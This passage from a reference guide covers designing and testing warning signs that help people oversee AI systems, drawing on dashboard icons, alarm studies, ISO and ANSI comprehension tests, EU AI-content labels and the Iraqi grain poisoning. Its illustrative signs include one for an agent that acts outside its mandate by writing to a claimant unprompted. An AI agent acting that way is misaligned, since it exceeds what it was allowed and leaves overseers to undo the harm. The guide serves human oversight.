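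A red ring with a diagonal bar would be a risky sign for an agent acting outside its mandate, even though it looks like the natural choice. On a wall, the sign means the reader must not do something. On a screen, beside an agent's action, it could mean that the overseer must not approve the action, that the agent had no permission for it, or that the software has already blocked it. An overseer who wrongly assumes the action has been blocked will leave the agent running.

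The sign for a check that did not run needs an outline that the warning signs don't use. A warning triangle would imply that a detector had found something, when nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

### Colour, and a cue that works without it

ISO 2575, the standard for vehicle dashboard symbols, uses red for immediate or imminent danger, yellow or amber for caution or a malfunction, and green for safe, normal operation. Blue is only for main-beam headlights, and white is for anything the other colours don't cover.

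The icons in the focus group did not use colour consistently. Several used green for automation that was on, but one carmaker used blue. White, grey and orange all stood for automation that was off, and the carmaker that used blue also used red for automation that was about to end. The participants' expectations were closer to the standard. Several read green as active, and one concluded, "So green means safe". Orange suggested caution to some, but also standby or normal running. One participant found blue ambiguous, calling it "a big question mark".

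Yellow or amber is the obvious choice for an uncertain or unfamiliar case, since it matches both the dashboard code and the warning triangle. (A later section covers how far colour meanings hold across cultures.) Green is a bad way to show that an AI system is merely running, because some people will take it to mean the output is safe.

A designer could instead pick a colour that has no established meaning. Carmakers tried this with turquoise exterior lamps that show other road users the car is driving itself. According to Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026), the Chinese company Li Auto introduced them in 2022, Mercedes followed a year later, and most Chinese brands then did the same. But China's lighting standard allows only white, yellow, amber and red on the outside of a car. In mid-2026 the industry ministry ordered carmakers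 to stop fitting the lamps, but it has not yet decided what to do about the hundreds of thousands of cars that already have them. Road users had also complained that the lamps were too bright and that some were at drivers' eye level.

Other regulators are moving in the opposite direction. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* describes an October 2026 draft rule from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, that would allow steady cyan lamps that light only when the automated system is driving and no person has to watch the road. *ADS marker lamps* (2026), by GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting experts, sets out a draft for the United Nations. It would make front and rear lamps compulsory, have them light automatically in fully automated mode, and forbid drivers to switch them by hand. By September the working draft covered lamps only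 "if fitted" and included a tentative clause letting countries prohibit them, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. GTB (2026) was still commenting on brightness and viewing angles in mid-November.

Both drafts tie the lamp to a specific condition. The American draft is the more useful model because it defines that condition by what a person no longer has to do, which tells people more than "automation on". But the American lamps would be optional, so a car with no cyan light might have a human driver or might be a driverless car whose maker left the lamps out. An unlit lamp would therefore be as ambiguous as an unlit warning triangle when nobody knows whether the check ran.

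Mercedes tested cars with the lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. Potter gives no figures from those trials on what other road users thought the lamps meant. A separate proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), lists three purposes for the lamps: social acceptance, traffic management and enforcement, and smooth passage for emergency vehicles. Police officers and ambulance crews can learn what a new colour means in training, but pedestrians have to learn it from seeing the lamps on the street.

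No sign should depend on colour alone. Around one man in twelve has some difficulty telling red from green, and overseers also send each other black-and-white printouts. Drivers can also read a traffic light by position, because red is always at the top or on one side. Each AI sign should differ from the others in outline or symbol and in its first word, so that an overseer can tell them apart in a greyscale screenshot.

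### Signal word

The definitions of DANGER, WARNING and CAUTION depend on bodily injury and rank hazards mainly by severity. An uncertainty detector instead estimates how likely an error is, so the two can rank the same cases in opposite order.

Suppose two claims each take five minutes to check. The first has a 12% chance of containing an error that would take 100 minutes to fix, so leaving it unchecked adds 12 minutes of work on average. The second has only a 2% chance of containing an error, but fixing it would take 1,000 minutes, so leaving it unchecked adds 20 minutes on average. If the signal word depended only on how likely an error was, the first claim would get the stronger word, although the second deserves attention more.

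Words that name the condition, such as UNSURE, UNFAMILIAR, NOT AUTHORISED and NOT CHECKED, avoid this ranking. They identify the problem as well as attracting attention, so the rest of the text can give the consequence and the instruction. They are less forceful than DANGER, which is a reason to keep that word for systems whose errors can injure someone, such as the hydrogen monitor on a ship.

### Two levels, three or four

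The simplest alarm has two levels, on and off. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarm displays, which add levels to show how likely the problem is to be real. Their test had four levels and just four participants, and the graded alarm helped only when the participants had a heavy workload.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarms with two, three and four levels. In the study, 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant, where an automatic control station inspected 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The students decided from the alarm alone whether to repair each container, while also doing subtraction sums to order chemicals. They lost two points for each needless repair and each missed fault.

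All three alarms had equally good detectors and raised some kind of alert on 68 of the 100 containers, leaving the other 32 green. They differed only in how they divided those 68 containers.

| Alarm | Colour | Alerts | Share that were real | Alerts that participants acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two levels | red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| three levels | red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
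| four levels | red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer needless repairs. If they chose at random among alerts of the same colour, their response rates imply about 22 needless repairs with two levels, 11 with three and 9 with four. The number of missed faults, which would usually be the more dangerous mistakes in a real plant, did not differ significantly between the alarms.

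The bottom row of the table casts doubt on whether the fourth level itself helped. Participants almost never acted on a yellow alert, so they were treating yellow like green. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that participants may have been using the four-level alarm as a two-level one with a stricter threshold.

A later experiment with 60 students tested this by adding a strict two-level alarm, which lit up only where the four-level alarm would have shown amber or red. Its alerts were real 69% of the time, and participants acted on nearly all of them. Participants with the strict alarm missed fewer faults than those with any other alarm, even though the alarm itself missed the most. The ordinary two-level alarm caught nearly every fault, but its users ignored many of its alerts. In this experiment, three levels were not significantly better than the ordinary two.

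The scoring helps to explain these results. Both kinds of mistake carried a two-point penalty, so a repair was worthwhile only if the container was more likely than not to be faulty. Someone who wanted only to avoid mistakes should have ignored the ordinary two-level alarm, because just 43% of its alerts were real. By the same reasoning, the right response to a yellow alert was to do nothing, just as with a green light. Extra alert levels are useful when they require different actions, and here there were only two actions to choose from.

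Three levels worked well when there were three possible actions, with red for repair, yellow for checking and green for carrying on. In an earlier experiment with the same simulated plant, some participants could check a container's raw data before deciding. Of these, the participants with two levels checked 92% of the alerts. Those with three levels also checked 92% of the yellow warnings, but they repaired 63% of the red-alarm containers without checking and got more of their ordering done.

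More levels can also do harm. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students search X-ray images of luggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items with the help of an automatic detector. One version showed either "Danger" or "Safe". Another added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less confident cases. When the detector was right 90% of the time, participants were better at distinguishing forbidden from harmless luggage with two messages than with four. With four, they did worse than the detector would have alone. At 70% and 80% reliability, the difference was not significant. Only six people worked at each reliability level, so this is weak evidence against assuming that extra levels are harmless. Colcombe tested two-level and three-level alerts on a cockpit traffic display and found that grading the alerts did not make up for the harm that a low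 alert threshold did to the pilot's other tasks.

The insurance office can work out what a second alert level would add. Out of 1,000 assessments, the detector with an AUROC of 0.90 flagged 14 of the 20 errors and 98 correct assessments. Adding a stricter threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would divide these flags as follows.

| Level | Errors | Correct assessments | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
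| upper | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| lower | 8 | 88 | 8% |
| no flag | 6 | 882 | 0.7% |

If a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 5%, the overseer should check claims at both flagged levels, and separating the two doesn't help her unless she is short of time. If she can check only 20 claims before five o'clock, for example, she should start with the 16 at the higher level. A second level would also be useful if the office decided to send any assessment with more than a 30% chance of error straight to an adjuster to redo.

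A strict two-level sign is the better starting point for an office with one response to a flag. It has a real cost, which the experiments understate because 30% of their cases were bad. In the example above, a sign that lit only at the upper level would leave 14 of the 20 errors unmarked. Designers who answer for missed errors will be tempted to lower the threshold, and whether that helps depends on whether overseers keep responding to the extra flags. (A later section covers experiments that show people a model's confidence directly.)

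### Placement

Nearly everyone noticed the file-cabinet warning that was on the object they were handling. The equivalent position on a screen is beside the figure or action that the sign concerns, on the way to the button that approves it. If the sign is in a corner of the window, the overseer has to work out which of several outputs it refers to.

Participants in the dashboard study complained repeatedly that icons were small, and one called an icon "very small—easily missed". But a sign can also be too prominent. The drivers who objected to turquoise lamps at eye level noticed them easily, and the designers of the yellow thumb found that a bold marker can hide the figure it refers to. Potter reports that the American draft rule would limit the number of lamps, fix their positions and keep them visually separate from a car's other lights. An AI sign could similarly have a fixed place beside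 the output, where it doesn't cover the figure, and a clear gap separating it from icons for unrelated matters such as new mail.

### The padlock and the case against an "all clear" sign

A designer may also want a green tick for outputs on which the detectors found nothing. Web browsers have tried something similar for about 30 years. The padlock in the address bar showed that the connection to a site used HTTPS, which prevents outsiders from reading or altering data sent between the browser and the site, but the padlock did not show whether the site itself was trustworthy.

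Many people took the browser padlock as a sign that a website was trustworthy. In a Google study described in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), participants looked at the padlock to judge whether a made-up online shop could be trusted. Google redesigned the padlock in 2016 because of such misunderstandings, yet in a 2021 study only 11% of participants knew precisely what it meant. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also use HTTPS, so they displayed the padlock too.

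The padlock had also stopped distinguishing one site from another. In 2013, 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS. By 2023, more than 95% of pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used it. Google therefore replaced the padlock with a "tune" icon, a neutral symbol that people associate with settings, and kept the warning for insecure connections. In trials of a neutral icon, users opened the site controls more often and did not report confusion.

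A green tick on an AI system's output would have both faults. The detector in the insurance example would put ticks on 888 of 1,000 assessments, including six wrong ones. The tick would be accurate if it meant "the detector found no problem", but an overseer could easily read it as "this figure is right". It would also add little, because 98% of all the assessments are correct, compared with 99.3% of the ticked ones. If a model repeats its mistakes, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did on SimpleQA, ticks based on agreement between samples would be much less accurate.

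Zhou's experiment offers limited evidence of how people respond when a good detector marks images as safe. In one mode, the software dimmed and hid every image it judged safe, so participants rechecked only the rest. Among the six people working with the 90% detector, this mode got the highest ratings on all five measures of trust, although only the difference in perceived reliability was significant. At that setting, the designers expected the software to hide three of every 30 forbidden items.

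Some positive signs may be worth including. The padlock was more informative when few sites used encryption, and a sign could also be informative if it marked a rare and specific fact, such as "An adjuster has checked this figure" or "Matches the repair invoice". The overseer would also be less likely to read such a sign as a general guarantee.

The overseer also needs to know that the detectors are working. A "check not run" sign covers a check that failed, but it won't appear if the software that displays the signs has crashed. A line of grey text such as "3 of 3 checks run" would solve this without a tick or any green. If the line is missing, she knows that something is wrong with the display. She could also click on the line to open the details, as with Chrome's tune icon.

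### An illustrative set of four signs

The four signs below are this reference's own untested example. They apply the choices above to the insurance office, and each sign has one alert level.

| Sign | Form | Wording | What the overseer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model unsure | yellow triangle with a black border and a question mark | UNSURE. Share of fault may be wrong. Check both drivers' statements. | check the figure against the evidence before approving it |
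| Unfamiliar input | yellow triangle with a black border, and one dot far from a cluster of dots | UNFAMILIAR. Unlike the claims we have checked. Assess by hand. | set the model's assessment aside and assess the claim by hand, or pass it to a colleague who knows this type of claim |
| Outside mandate | red octagon with a white arrow leaving a box | NOT AUTHORISED. Agent is writing to the claimant. Stop it now. | stop the agent, then find out what it has already done |
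| Check not run | grey square with a dashed outline and nothing inside | NOT CHECKED. The confidence check failed. Run it again. | run the check again, and if it fails again, review the claim as if the office had no detector |

The software would fill in the middle part of the wording for each case, and all the words would stay visible without a click. Keeping them visible matters most for the two triangles, which are hard to tell apart when small. They share an outline because both mark a possible problem with the output, but they require different actions.

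If a claim is both uncertain and unfamiliar, the display should show UNFAMILIAR, since assessing the claim by hand will also settle the uncertain figure. NOT AUTHORISED should take priority over every other sign, because an agent acting outside its mandate can do further damage while the overseer rechecks a figure. NOT CHECKED should appear alongside any other sign, because a flag from one detector is not evidence that the others ran.

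Few people would guess what the dots or the arrow leaving the box mean. These symbols are for overseers who see them every week, and newcomers would depend on the words. Drivers in many countries already know the octagon as a stop sign, which should prompt a quick response, but an overseer in a hurry might think the software has already stopped the agent. The wording "Stop it now" makes clear that she has to stop it herself. If the software has already paused the agent, or the letter has already gone out, the wording has to change, because stopping the agent would be unnecessary or too late.

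## Testing whether people understand the signs

The four signs for the insurance office are guesses until testers try them on people who had no part in the design. In a comprehension test, testers show these people a sign and ask what it means. The comprehension rate is the share who state the intended meaning correctly. Testers also count critical confusions, which are wrong readings that could lead to harm, such as taking a warning for permission. A sign that puzzles ten people in a hundred may be acceptable if all ten ask a colleague, but not if all ten press "approve".

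### Open questions: ISO 9186-1

ISO's basic test is ISO 9186-1. Each person sees one symbol per page and writes an answer to the question "What do you think this symbol means?" If the symbol calls for an action, they also write what action to take. People who can't think of a meaning write "Don't know". The symbol's score is the percentage of correct answers. The standards body that will adopt the symbol sets the pass mark and may also require tests in several countries.

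Several rules stop the test from giving the answer away. Each person sees only one version of any sign and no more than 15 signs in total. The order varies from person to person, and the symbols appear without explanatory text. If no version succeeds, the fallback is to add text to the symbol or explain it in a manual or training.

Testers also have to describe where a person would expect to see the symbol or, preferably, show the place in a photograph. For the insurance office, the obvious choice is a screenshot of the assessment screen. But if the screenshot for the "unfamiliar input" sign showed a claim for a vintage fire engine, people could work out the sign's meaning from the claim. Blurring the claim's details would prevent this.

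ISO normally specifies a test image at least 28 mm across, but a symbol that will be smaller in use must be tested at its real size. An icon beside a figure on a screen is usually a few millimetres wide. A designer who tests the triangles at 28 mm will learn little about whether an overseer can tell them apart in a list of forty claims.

The 2014 edition of ISO 9186-1 is still in force, but ISO lists it as due for revision. The revision project began in June 2025. BSI published the British issue of the draft, *BS ISO 9186-1 Graphical symbols* (2026), in August, and the public comment period in Germany ended on 6 November. Anyone planning a test in 2027 should check whether the new edition is out.

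### Matching symbols to known conditions: ISO 9186-3

A person may answer "Don't know" because the drawing is bad or because they have never heard of what it stands for. A new clerk could fail to understand the dots in the "unfamiliar input" sign only because nobody has told her that an AI system can receive unfamiliar input. ISO therefore considers open questions unsuitable when participants don't know the specialised condition a symbol represents, and provides a different method, ISO 9186-3, for symbols aimed at people who do.

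Participants first learn about the conditions and show that they understand them. They then see each symbol next to a list of the conditions and choose the one it stands for, or "none of these". Sometimes "none of these" is the right answer, so that participants can't find every match by elimination.

Elimination is a particular problem with only four signs, since an overseer who recognises three can work out the fourth without knowing it. The office could add other icons from the same screen to the test, such as those for new mail and suspected fraud. This would also show whether overseers confuse the AI signs with those icons.

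ISO 9186-2 covers a simpler test of whether people can make out the parts of the drawing. At its real size, the "unfamiliar input" sign might look like a cluster of dots with one dot apart, or like a smudge. If people see a smudge, the designer should enlarge the dots. If they see the dots clearly but don't know what the sign means, the designer needs a different picture or has to rely on the words. It makes sense to run this test before spending money on the others.

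Open questions suit signs for the public and for overseers on their first day, because neither group has been trained, while matching suits trained overseers. The office should run both, starting with open questions, because trained people can no longer show how a newcomer would read the sign. Open questions also reveal readings that nobody thought to list.

A matching test given straight after training measures fresh memory. An overseer may see "outside mandate" only once every few months, so the office should repeat the test some weeks later. ISO reviewed ISO 9186-3 in 2024 and kept it unchanged.

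People who supervise autonomous drones have a job much like the AI overseer's. Friedrich, Richards and Huttner (2024), in *Evaluation of Icons to Support Safety Risk Monitoring*, evaluated icons for monitoring the safety risks of small autonomous aircraft. In some drone control stations, one remote pilot supervises several aircraft using icons that change hue as the state of a safety-critical system changes. A matching test for such icons has to include each icon in every hue, because a person may recognise the battery symbol without knowing what an amber battery means. An AI sign with two alert levels would likewise have to be tested at both levels.

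### ANSI's pass marks

ANSI's procedure also uses open questions, but it sets pass marks of at least 85% correct answers and no more than 5% critical confusions. The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), written for a redesign of 40 American safety symbols, describes how to run such a test. Small groups sit in a quiet room and fill in booklets, each with the symbols in a different order. One group sees the old designs and another the new ones, so the designers can check whether the redesign has made any symbol harder to understand.

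The tester reads from a script that explains what counts as an answer, using a symbol of a hand near gears as the example. "Gears and hand", with the action "be careful", is a poor answer because it describes the picture without showing that the person understands the danger. A good answer says that moving gears could injure you and that you should keep your hand away from the machine. The tester also reassures people that the test is assessing the symbols, not them.

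According to the protocol, some symbols are very unlikely to reach 85% among the general public. Its examples are the symbols for radiation, biohazard, radio frequency and laser, hazards that are unfamiliar in many places and may have no concrete image to draw. A model's uncertainty and its unfamiliar inputs present the same two problems, so a symbol-only AI sign will probably fail the American test if it is tested on members of the public.

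For trained overseers, 85% is too low a target. If three overseers in an office of twenty can't say what "outside mandate" means, the office can retrain them, which is impossible with passers-by. The 85% target is still useful for choosing between designs, since a sign that needs less training is better. But the office should check that each overseer knows all four signs before she starts work.

### How the test method changes the score

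The same symbols can pass or fail depending on how the tester asks about them. Brantley (2005), in *Oral and Written Symbol Comprehension Testing*, showed 31 safety symbols to 100 people, 20 for each of five versions of the test. In some versions, the experimenter asked people to say more about answers that were wrong or only partly right.

| Test method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| written, no follow-up | 66.6% |
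| written, follow-up at the end | 81.3% |
| spoken, no follow-up | 56.6% |
| spoken, follow-up at the end | 86.9% |
| spoken, follow-up after each weak answer | 81.8% |

Follow-up questions made a significant difference, but whether people wrote or spoke their answers did not. The average score was 61.6% in the written and spoken tests without follow-up questions and 84.1% in those with them at the end. One reason is that people often forgot to say what they would do, although the instructions told them to, and remembered when the experimenter asked again. Others looked at the symbol more carefully the second time.

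The higher figure overestimates how well people will read a sign at work. The experimenter followed up only the weak answers, so the follow-up questions could raise scores but almost never lower them. Those questions also hinted that something was missing, and an overseer with forty claims to clear gets no such hint. The office should therefore calculate the comprehension rate from first answers and use follow-up questions to find out why people went wrong. The test should include a separate box for the action so that nobody forgets to give it.

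Multiple-choice questions are even easier. Wolff and Wogalter (1998) compared them with open questions in *Comprehension of pictorial symbols*. Brantley reports their conclusion that multiple choice inflates comprehension scores and lacks ecological validity, meaning that the test is too unlike real use, where people have no list of meanings to choose from.

Guessing accounts for part of the inflation. If 40% of people know a symbol and the rest choose at random among four answers, another 15% will guess right and the score will be 55%. Implausible wrong answers raise the score further, because people can rule them out without understanding the symbol. Multiple choice also hides confusion that the tester didn't foresee. If 10% of overseers would mistake the dots for a map of accident sites, the tester will find out only if "map of accident sites" is one of the options.

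Scoring open answers takes judgement, and the 1991 protocol left it to the designer, who has an interest in the result. Brantley's approach is safer. Three independent judges scored every answer, and the majority score counted when they disagreed. They marked an answer correct only if it showed that the person understood the hazard or instruction and knew a suitable response.

Disagreements between judges can decide whether a sign passes. Suppose two judges score 50 answers. One marks 43 correct and the other 41, and they agree on 46 of the 50. That is 92% agreement, but judges who mark most answers correct will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

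κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Here the judges would both mark an answer correct by chance 0.86 × 0.82 = 71% of the time, and both mark it wrong 0.14 × 0.18 = 3% of the time. So *c* is about 0.73 and κ is about 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Even with a kappa of 0.70, the result here depends on four disputed answers. Both judges accepted 40 of the 50 answers (80%), and at least one judge accepted 44 (88%), so ANSI's 85% threshold falls between the two. The judges should settle such cases by improving the scoring guide and then rescoring all the answers, without knowing which version of the sign each person saw.

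### Scoring the "unfamiliar input" sign

Suppose the office tests the complete "unfamiliar input" sign on 50 claims adjusters who have never seen it. The words beside the dots are "UNFAMILIAR. Unlike the claims we have checked. Assess by hand." The sign appears at its real size beside a blurred claim. The adjusters explain in their own words what the sign means and what they would do, because a person can copy out "assess by hand" without understanding why. A scoring guide written before the test might sort their answers like this.

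| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "We haven't dealt with this sort of claim before, so I'd ignore the computer's figure and work it out myself." | correct |
| "It's not like our usual claims. I'd give it to someone who knows about them." | correct |
| "There's something odd here. Be careful." | wrong, because it gives neither the problem nor a specific action |
| "Don't know." | wrong |
| "The computer isn't sure. I'd check its figure against the statements." | wrong, and possibly a critical confusion |
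| "We've checked this one by hand. I'd approve it." | critical confusion |
| "The claimant might be a fraudster. I'd refuse to pay." | critical confusion |

An adjuster in a hurry could notice only the words "we have checked" and "by hand" and think the sign means "we've checked this one by hand". If even one or two people read it that way, the office should reword the sign, for example as "Unlike past claims. Do your own assessment."

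"The computer isn't sure" is hard to classify. It is the correct meaning of the other yellow triangle, and an adjuster who gave this answer would at least look at the evidence. But she would start from the model's figure, which she should set aside. Counting the answer as a critical confusion is safer. This decision can change the result. If two adjusters made one of the confusions in the bottom rows and three more gave this answer, the rate of critical confusion would be 10% with this answer counted, which fails, or 4% without it, which passes.

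The symbol also needs to be tested without its words, because overseers who know the set will look for the picture first. Some adjusters might mistake the dots for a map and conclude that the accident happened outside the area the policy covers. If they refused a valid claim for that reason, it would be another critical confusion.

### How many people to test

ANSI recommended a sample of 50 people in the 1998 edition of its standard, according to Brantley. At that size, 43 correct answers (86%) is the lowest passing score. But another 50 adjusters would probably score slightly differently, so the result only estimates how many adjusters in general would understand the sign.

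A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For a share *p* of *n* people, one good method is the Wilson interval, which runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96. For 43 correct answers out of 50, the interval runs from about 74% to 93%. The sign has passed, but as many as a quarter of all adjusters might still misunderstand it. For the lower end of the interval to be above 85%, at least 48 of the 50 would have to answer correctly.

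A sign that only 80% of adjusters would understand has a 19% chance of scoring 43 or more out of 50 and passing by luck. The risk grows if the office tests several versions and keeps the best. With three such versions, each tested on a different 50 people, the chance that at least one passes is 47%. The office should therefore test the winning version again on new people.

Critical confusions are rarer and need larger samples. Two confusions in 50 is 4%, which is within ANSI's limit, but the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 13%. A small test with no confusions is also weak evidence. If 5% of adjusters would make a critical confusion, the chance that *n* people make none is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is 36% for 20 people and 8% for 50. It first falls below 5% at 59 people, so the office needs at least that many, with no confusions, to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate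 is below 5%. With one confusion it needs 93 people, and with two it needs 124.

Most offices don't have 60 adjusters who have never seen the signs. A vendor or a standards body could recruit them across many offices, which is a practical reason to use one set of signs everywhere. A single office can still learn a lot from ten people, because if three of them misread a sign in the same way, it is worth fixing whatever the exact error rate.

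### How established signs score

Even official safety signs are often misunderstood. In *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees*, Gungor (2023) tested 22 signs from ISO's register on 139 workers at a factory in western Turkey. The average score was 66.6%, even though 83.5% of the workers had received workplace training on safety signs. Thirteen signs reached 67%, which Gungor gives as ISO's acceptance level, and five passed ANSI's 85%.

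| Sign | Chose the right meaning | Most popular wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| evacuation assembly point | 99% | people nearby (1%) |
| radioactive material | 94% | aircraft flight area (3%) |
| break to obtain access | 49% | danger of breaking glass (31%) |
| machinery may start automatically | 41% | biological hazard (35%) |
| overhead obstacle | 35% | falling objects (39%) |
| location of a heart defibrillator | 27% | high voltage could stop your heart (41%) |
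| toxic material | 22% | danger of death (73%) |

Some wrong choices could do much more harm than others. A worker who thinks the skull on the toxic material sign means "danger of death" will at least keep away from the substance, but may not know to wear gloves or a mask. Gungor suggests that the skull misled people because electrical panels in Turkey carried it for decades with the words "danger of death". Mistaking the defibrillator sign for a high-voltage warning is more worrying, because a worker may then avoid the device that could save a colleague's life.

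The sign for breaking glass to get out is a green square, the format ISO uses for escape routes, but nearly a third of the workers thought it was a hazard warning. Since its shape and colour did not prevent this mistake, designers of an AI sign should not rely on a yellow triangle to correct a misleading picture.

The result for the radioactive material sign is more encouraging. Its three blades around a dot look nothing like radiation, and the 1991 protocol listed radiation among the messages least likely to pass, but 94% of the factory workers chose the right meaning. People can evidently learn an arbitrary symbol for an invisible hazard, as they must with the AI signs.

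Gungor used multiple-choice questions with four answers, so the scores are probably too high. If everyone who didn't know a sign had guessed at random, an average of 66.6% would mean that about 55% knew the signs. But the guesses were not random. For the sign showing that a door slides left to open, 66 people chose the right answer and 73 a wrong one, but nobody chose "Refrigerator can move", so people who didn't know the sign were in effect choosing among three answers. The participants were volunteers in an online survey, and all but one were men.

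Chemical hazard labels did no better among hospital cleaners in Tehran, who handle dangerous products every day. *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* (Mehrifar, Ramezanifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 signs with 68 cleaners at four hospitals. Only the signs for flammable substances and environmental harm passed 85%, both with 88%. The sign for gas under pressure scored 38%, and the one for skin irritants scored 25%, although skin irritation is a common risk of cleaning work.

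The cleaners saw each sign together with its meaning and answered "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I do not know", scoring a point for "Correct". Someone who believed every caption would have had a perfect score, so these percentages don't measure comprehension in ISO's sense. The low percentages at least show that many cleaners were unfamiliar with the signs, but even where the percentage is high, people might not have been able to explain the sign without its caption.

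Results also differed widely between the hospitals. At one, 18 of 20 cleaners recognised the sign for radioactive material, compared with 6 of 18 at another. The groups are small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A comprehension rate measured at one workplace may therefore not hold at another, so an insurer should be wary of adopting a vendor's AI signs just because they tested well in a hospital.

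### The EU icons for AI-generated content

In June 2026 the European Commission published a set of user-tested official icons for AI-generated content. The icons appear in its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), and all use the capital letters "AI". One adds the word GENERATED, for content that AI made entirely, and another adds MODIFIED, for human work that AI has partly changed. The basic icon has only the letters, and publishers can add their own text or link it to further information.

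The icons help publishers comply with Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake (realistic images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic) must disclose that AI made or altered it. The same duty covers AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The disclosure can be more discreet for obviously artistic or satirical works.

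The duty to disclose is binding, but the icons are optional. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* states that using them does not by itself establish compliance. The Code is also voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to using the EU icon or an equivalent label that meets the Code's design and placement rules, such as being visible without a click. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have recognised the Code as an appropriate way to demonstrate compliance, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, a notice from NEMO, a network of European museums.

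The user tests took place in several EU countries and covered how authentic people thought the content was and whether they noticed, recognised, understood and trusted the icon. According to the Code, people noticed all the designs well, but versions with a clear text label such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Participants also said the text made it clearer what AI had done. The Commission therefore added the words GENERATED and MODIFIED to two of the icons.

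The Commission's web page claims more broadly that adding text improved performance "across all measures". The two statements may be compatible, since some of the improvements could have been too small to be statistically significant, but nobody outside the project can check. According to the Code, the findings and methodology will be made public, but the Commission does not appear to have released them by early December 2026. The Code gives no sample size, question wording, comprehension rates or count of critical confusions. An increase in comprehension from 40% to 60% and one from 90% to 95% could both be statistically significant, but they would have very different implications for a designer.

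The result is still plausible. In the dashboard study, people also found icons with text easier to understand, and the European Commission tells editors of its own websites to avoid most icons because users find words easier and icons can be ambiguous. Even so, the Code requires only the letters "AI" and encourages publishers to add "generated" or "modified". One possible reason, which the marketing news site PPC Land attributes to the law firm Bird & Bird, is that "generated" may imply that a work has no human author, which could weaken its copyright protection.

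The icons mark only where content came from, which does not determine whether it is accurate. The Code states explicitly that disclosure is not meant to inform people about trustworthiness. The insurance overseer's assessments all come from AI, so the GENERATED icon would appear on every one as another permanent reminder.

Understanding such a label is also different from trusting it. In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), 911 people judged social media posts with one of ten label designs or, in a control group, no label. The labels significantly affected whether people believed that AI had made or edited the content, but trust in the labels varied significantly. A comprehension test of an AI warning sign would not detect this difference unless it also measured whether people believed the sign.

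People also confuse origin with truth when they use the labels. Koltermann (2026), in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, describes research on labels for AI-generated images by Sandra Höltervennhoff of CISPA, a German centre for information security. The main experiment had 1,342 participants, according to the Horst Görtz Institute's *AI labels in practice*. They doubted true content more when it carried an AI label, and believed false content more when it carried no label. Participants treated a missing label as a sign of truth, much as web users took the browser padlock as a sign of honesty.

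The ISO and ANSI tests can't detect this mistake, because every question in them begins with a symbol. The insurance office should therefore include a few assessments with no sign and ask what the adjuster can conclude about the figure. It should count "The checks found no problem, but it could still be wrong" as correct and "The figure is right" as a critical confusion.

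## Testing the signs across languages and cultures

The 50 claims adjusters in the last example all worked in English. A vendor that also sells the four signs in Germany, Japan, Egypt and Kenya needs to know whether a passing score in one country holds in the others. Some symbols have done about equally well everywhere researchers tested them. Others failed badly with people outside the group that designed them, sometimes with fatal results.

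### Treated grain in Iraq

In the autumn of 1971 Iraqi farmers received seed grain coated with methylmercury, a fungicide that protects seed from mould and poisons anyone who eats it. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Conference on Intoxication due to Alkylmercury Treated Seed* (1974), 73,000 tonnes of wheat and 22,000 tonnes of barley were shipped, and distribution ran from mid-September to early December. Many families baked bread with the wheat. The first patients reached hospital on 21 December, and by 27 March 1972 hospitals had admitted 6,148 people, of whom 452 died. *An outbreak of organomercury poisoning among Iraqi farmers* (1976) gives a later count of 6,530 admissions and 459 deaths. Neither death count includes people who died at home. One of the mercury experts WHO sent to Iraq later put the deaths at 10,000 in an article for Project Syndicate, but the conference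 concluded that nobody had the data to estimate a total.

EBSCO's *Fungicide-Tainted Grain Poisons Thousands of Iraqis* describes three warnings on the grain: a red dye, the word "poison" in English or Spanish, and a skull and crossbones. Most of the farmers could not read any language, so the word was useless. Shulamit Binah, in a Times of Israel blog, adds that the sacks packed in Mexico were marked in Spanish. The dye warned only people who knew why it was there. Some farmers washed it off and assumed the grain was then safe, and children in Iraq supposedly liked the pink bread. It is not known how many farmers recognised the skull.

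Unreadable labels explain only part of the disaster. According to the expert's account in Project Syndicate, the farmers were told to plant the grain and not to eat it. But it arrived after the sowing season, recent harvests had been poor, and the farmers distrusted the government. So some first tried the grain on chickens and sheep, which seemed fine for weeks.

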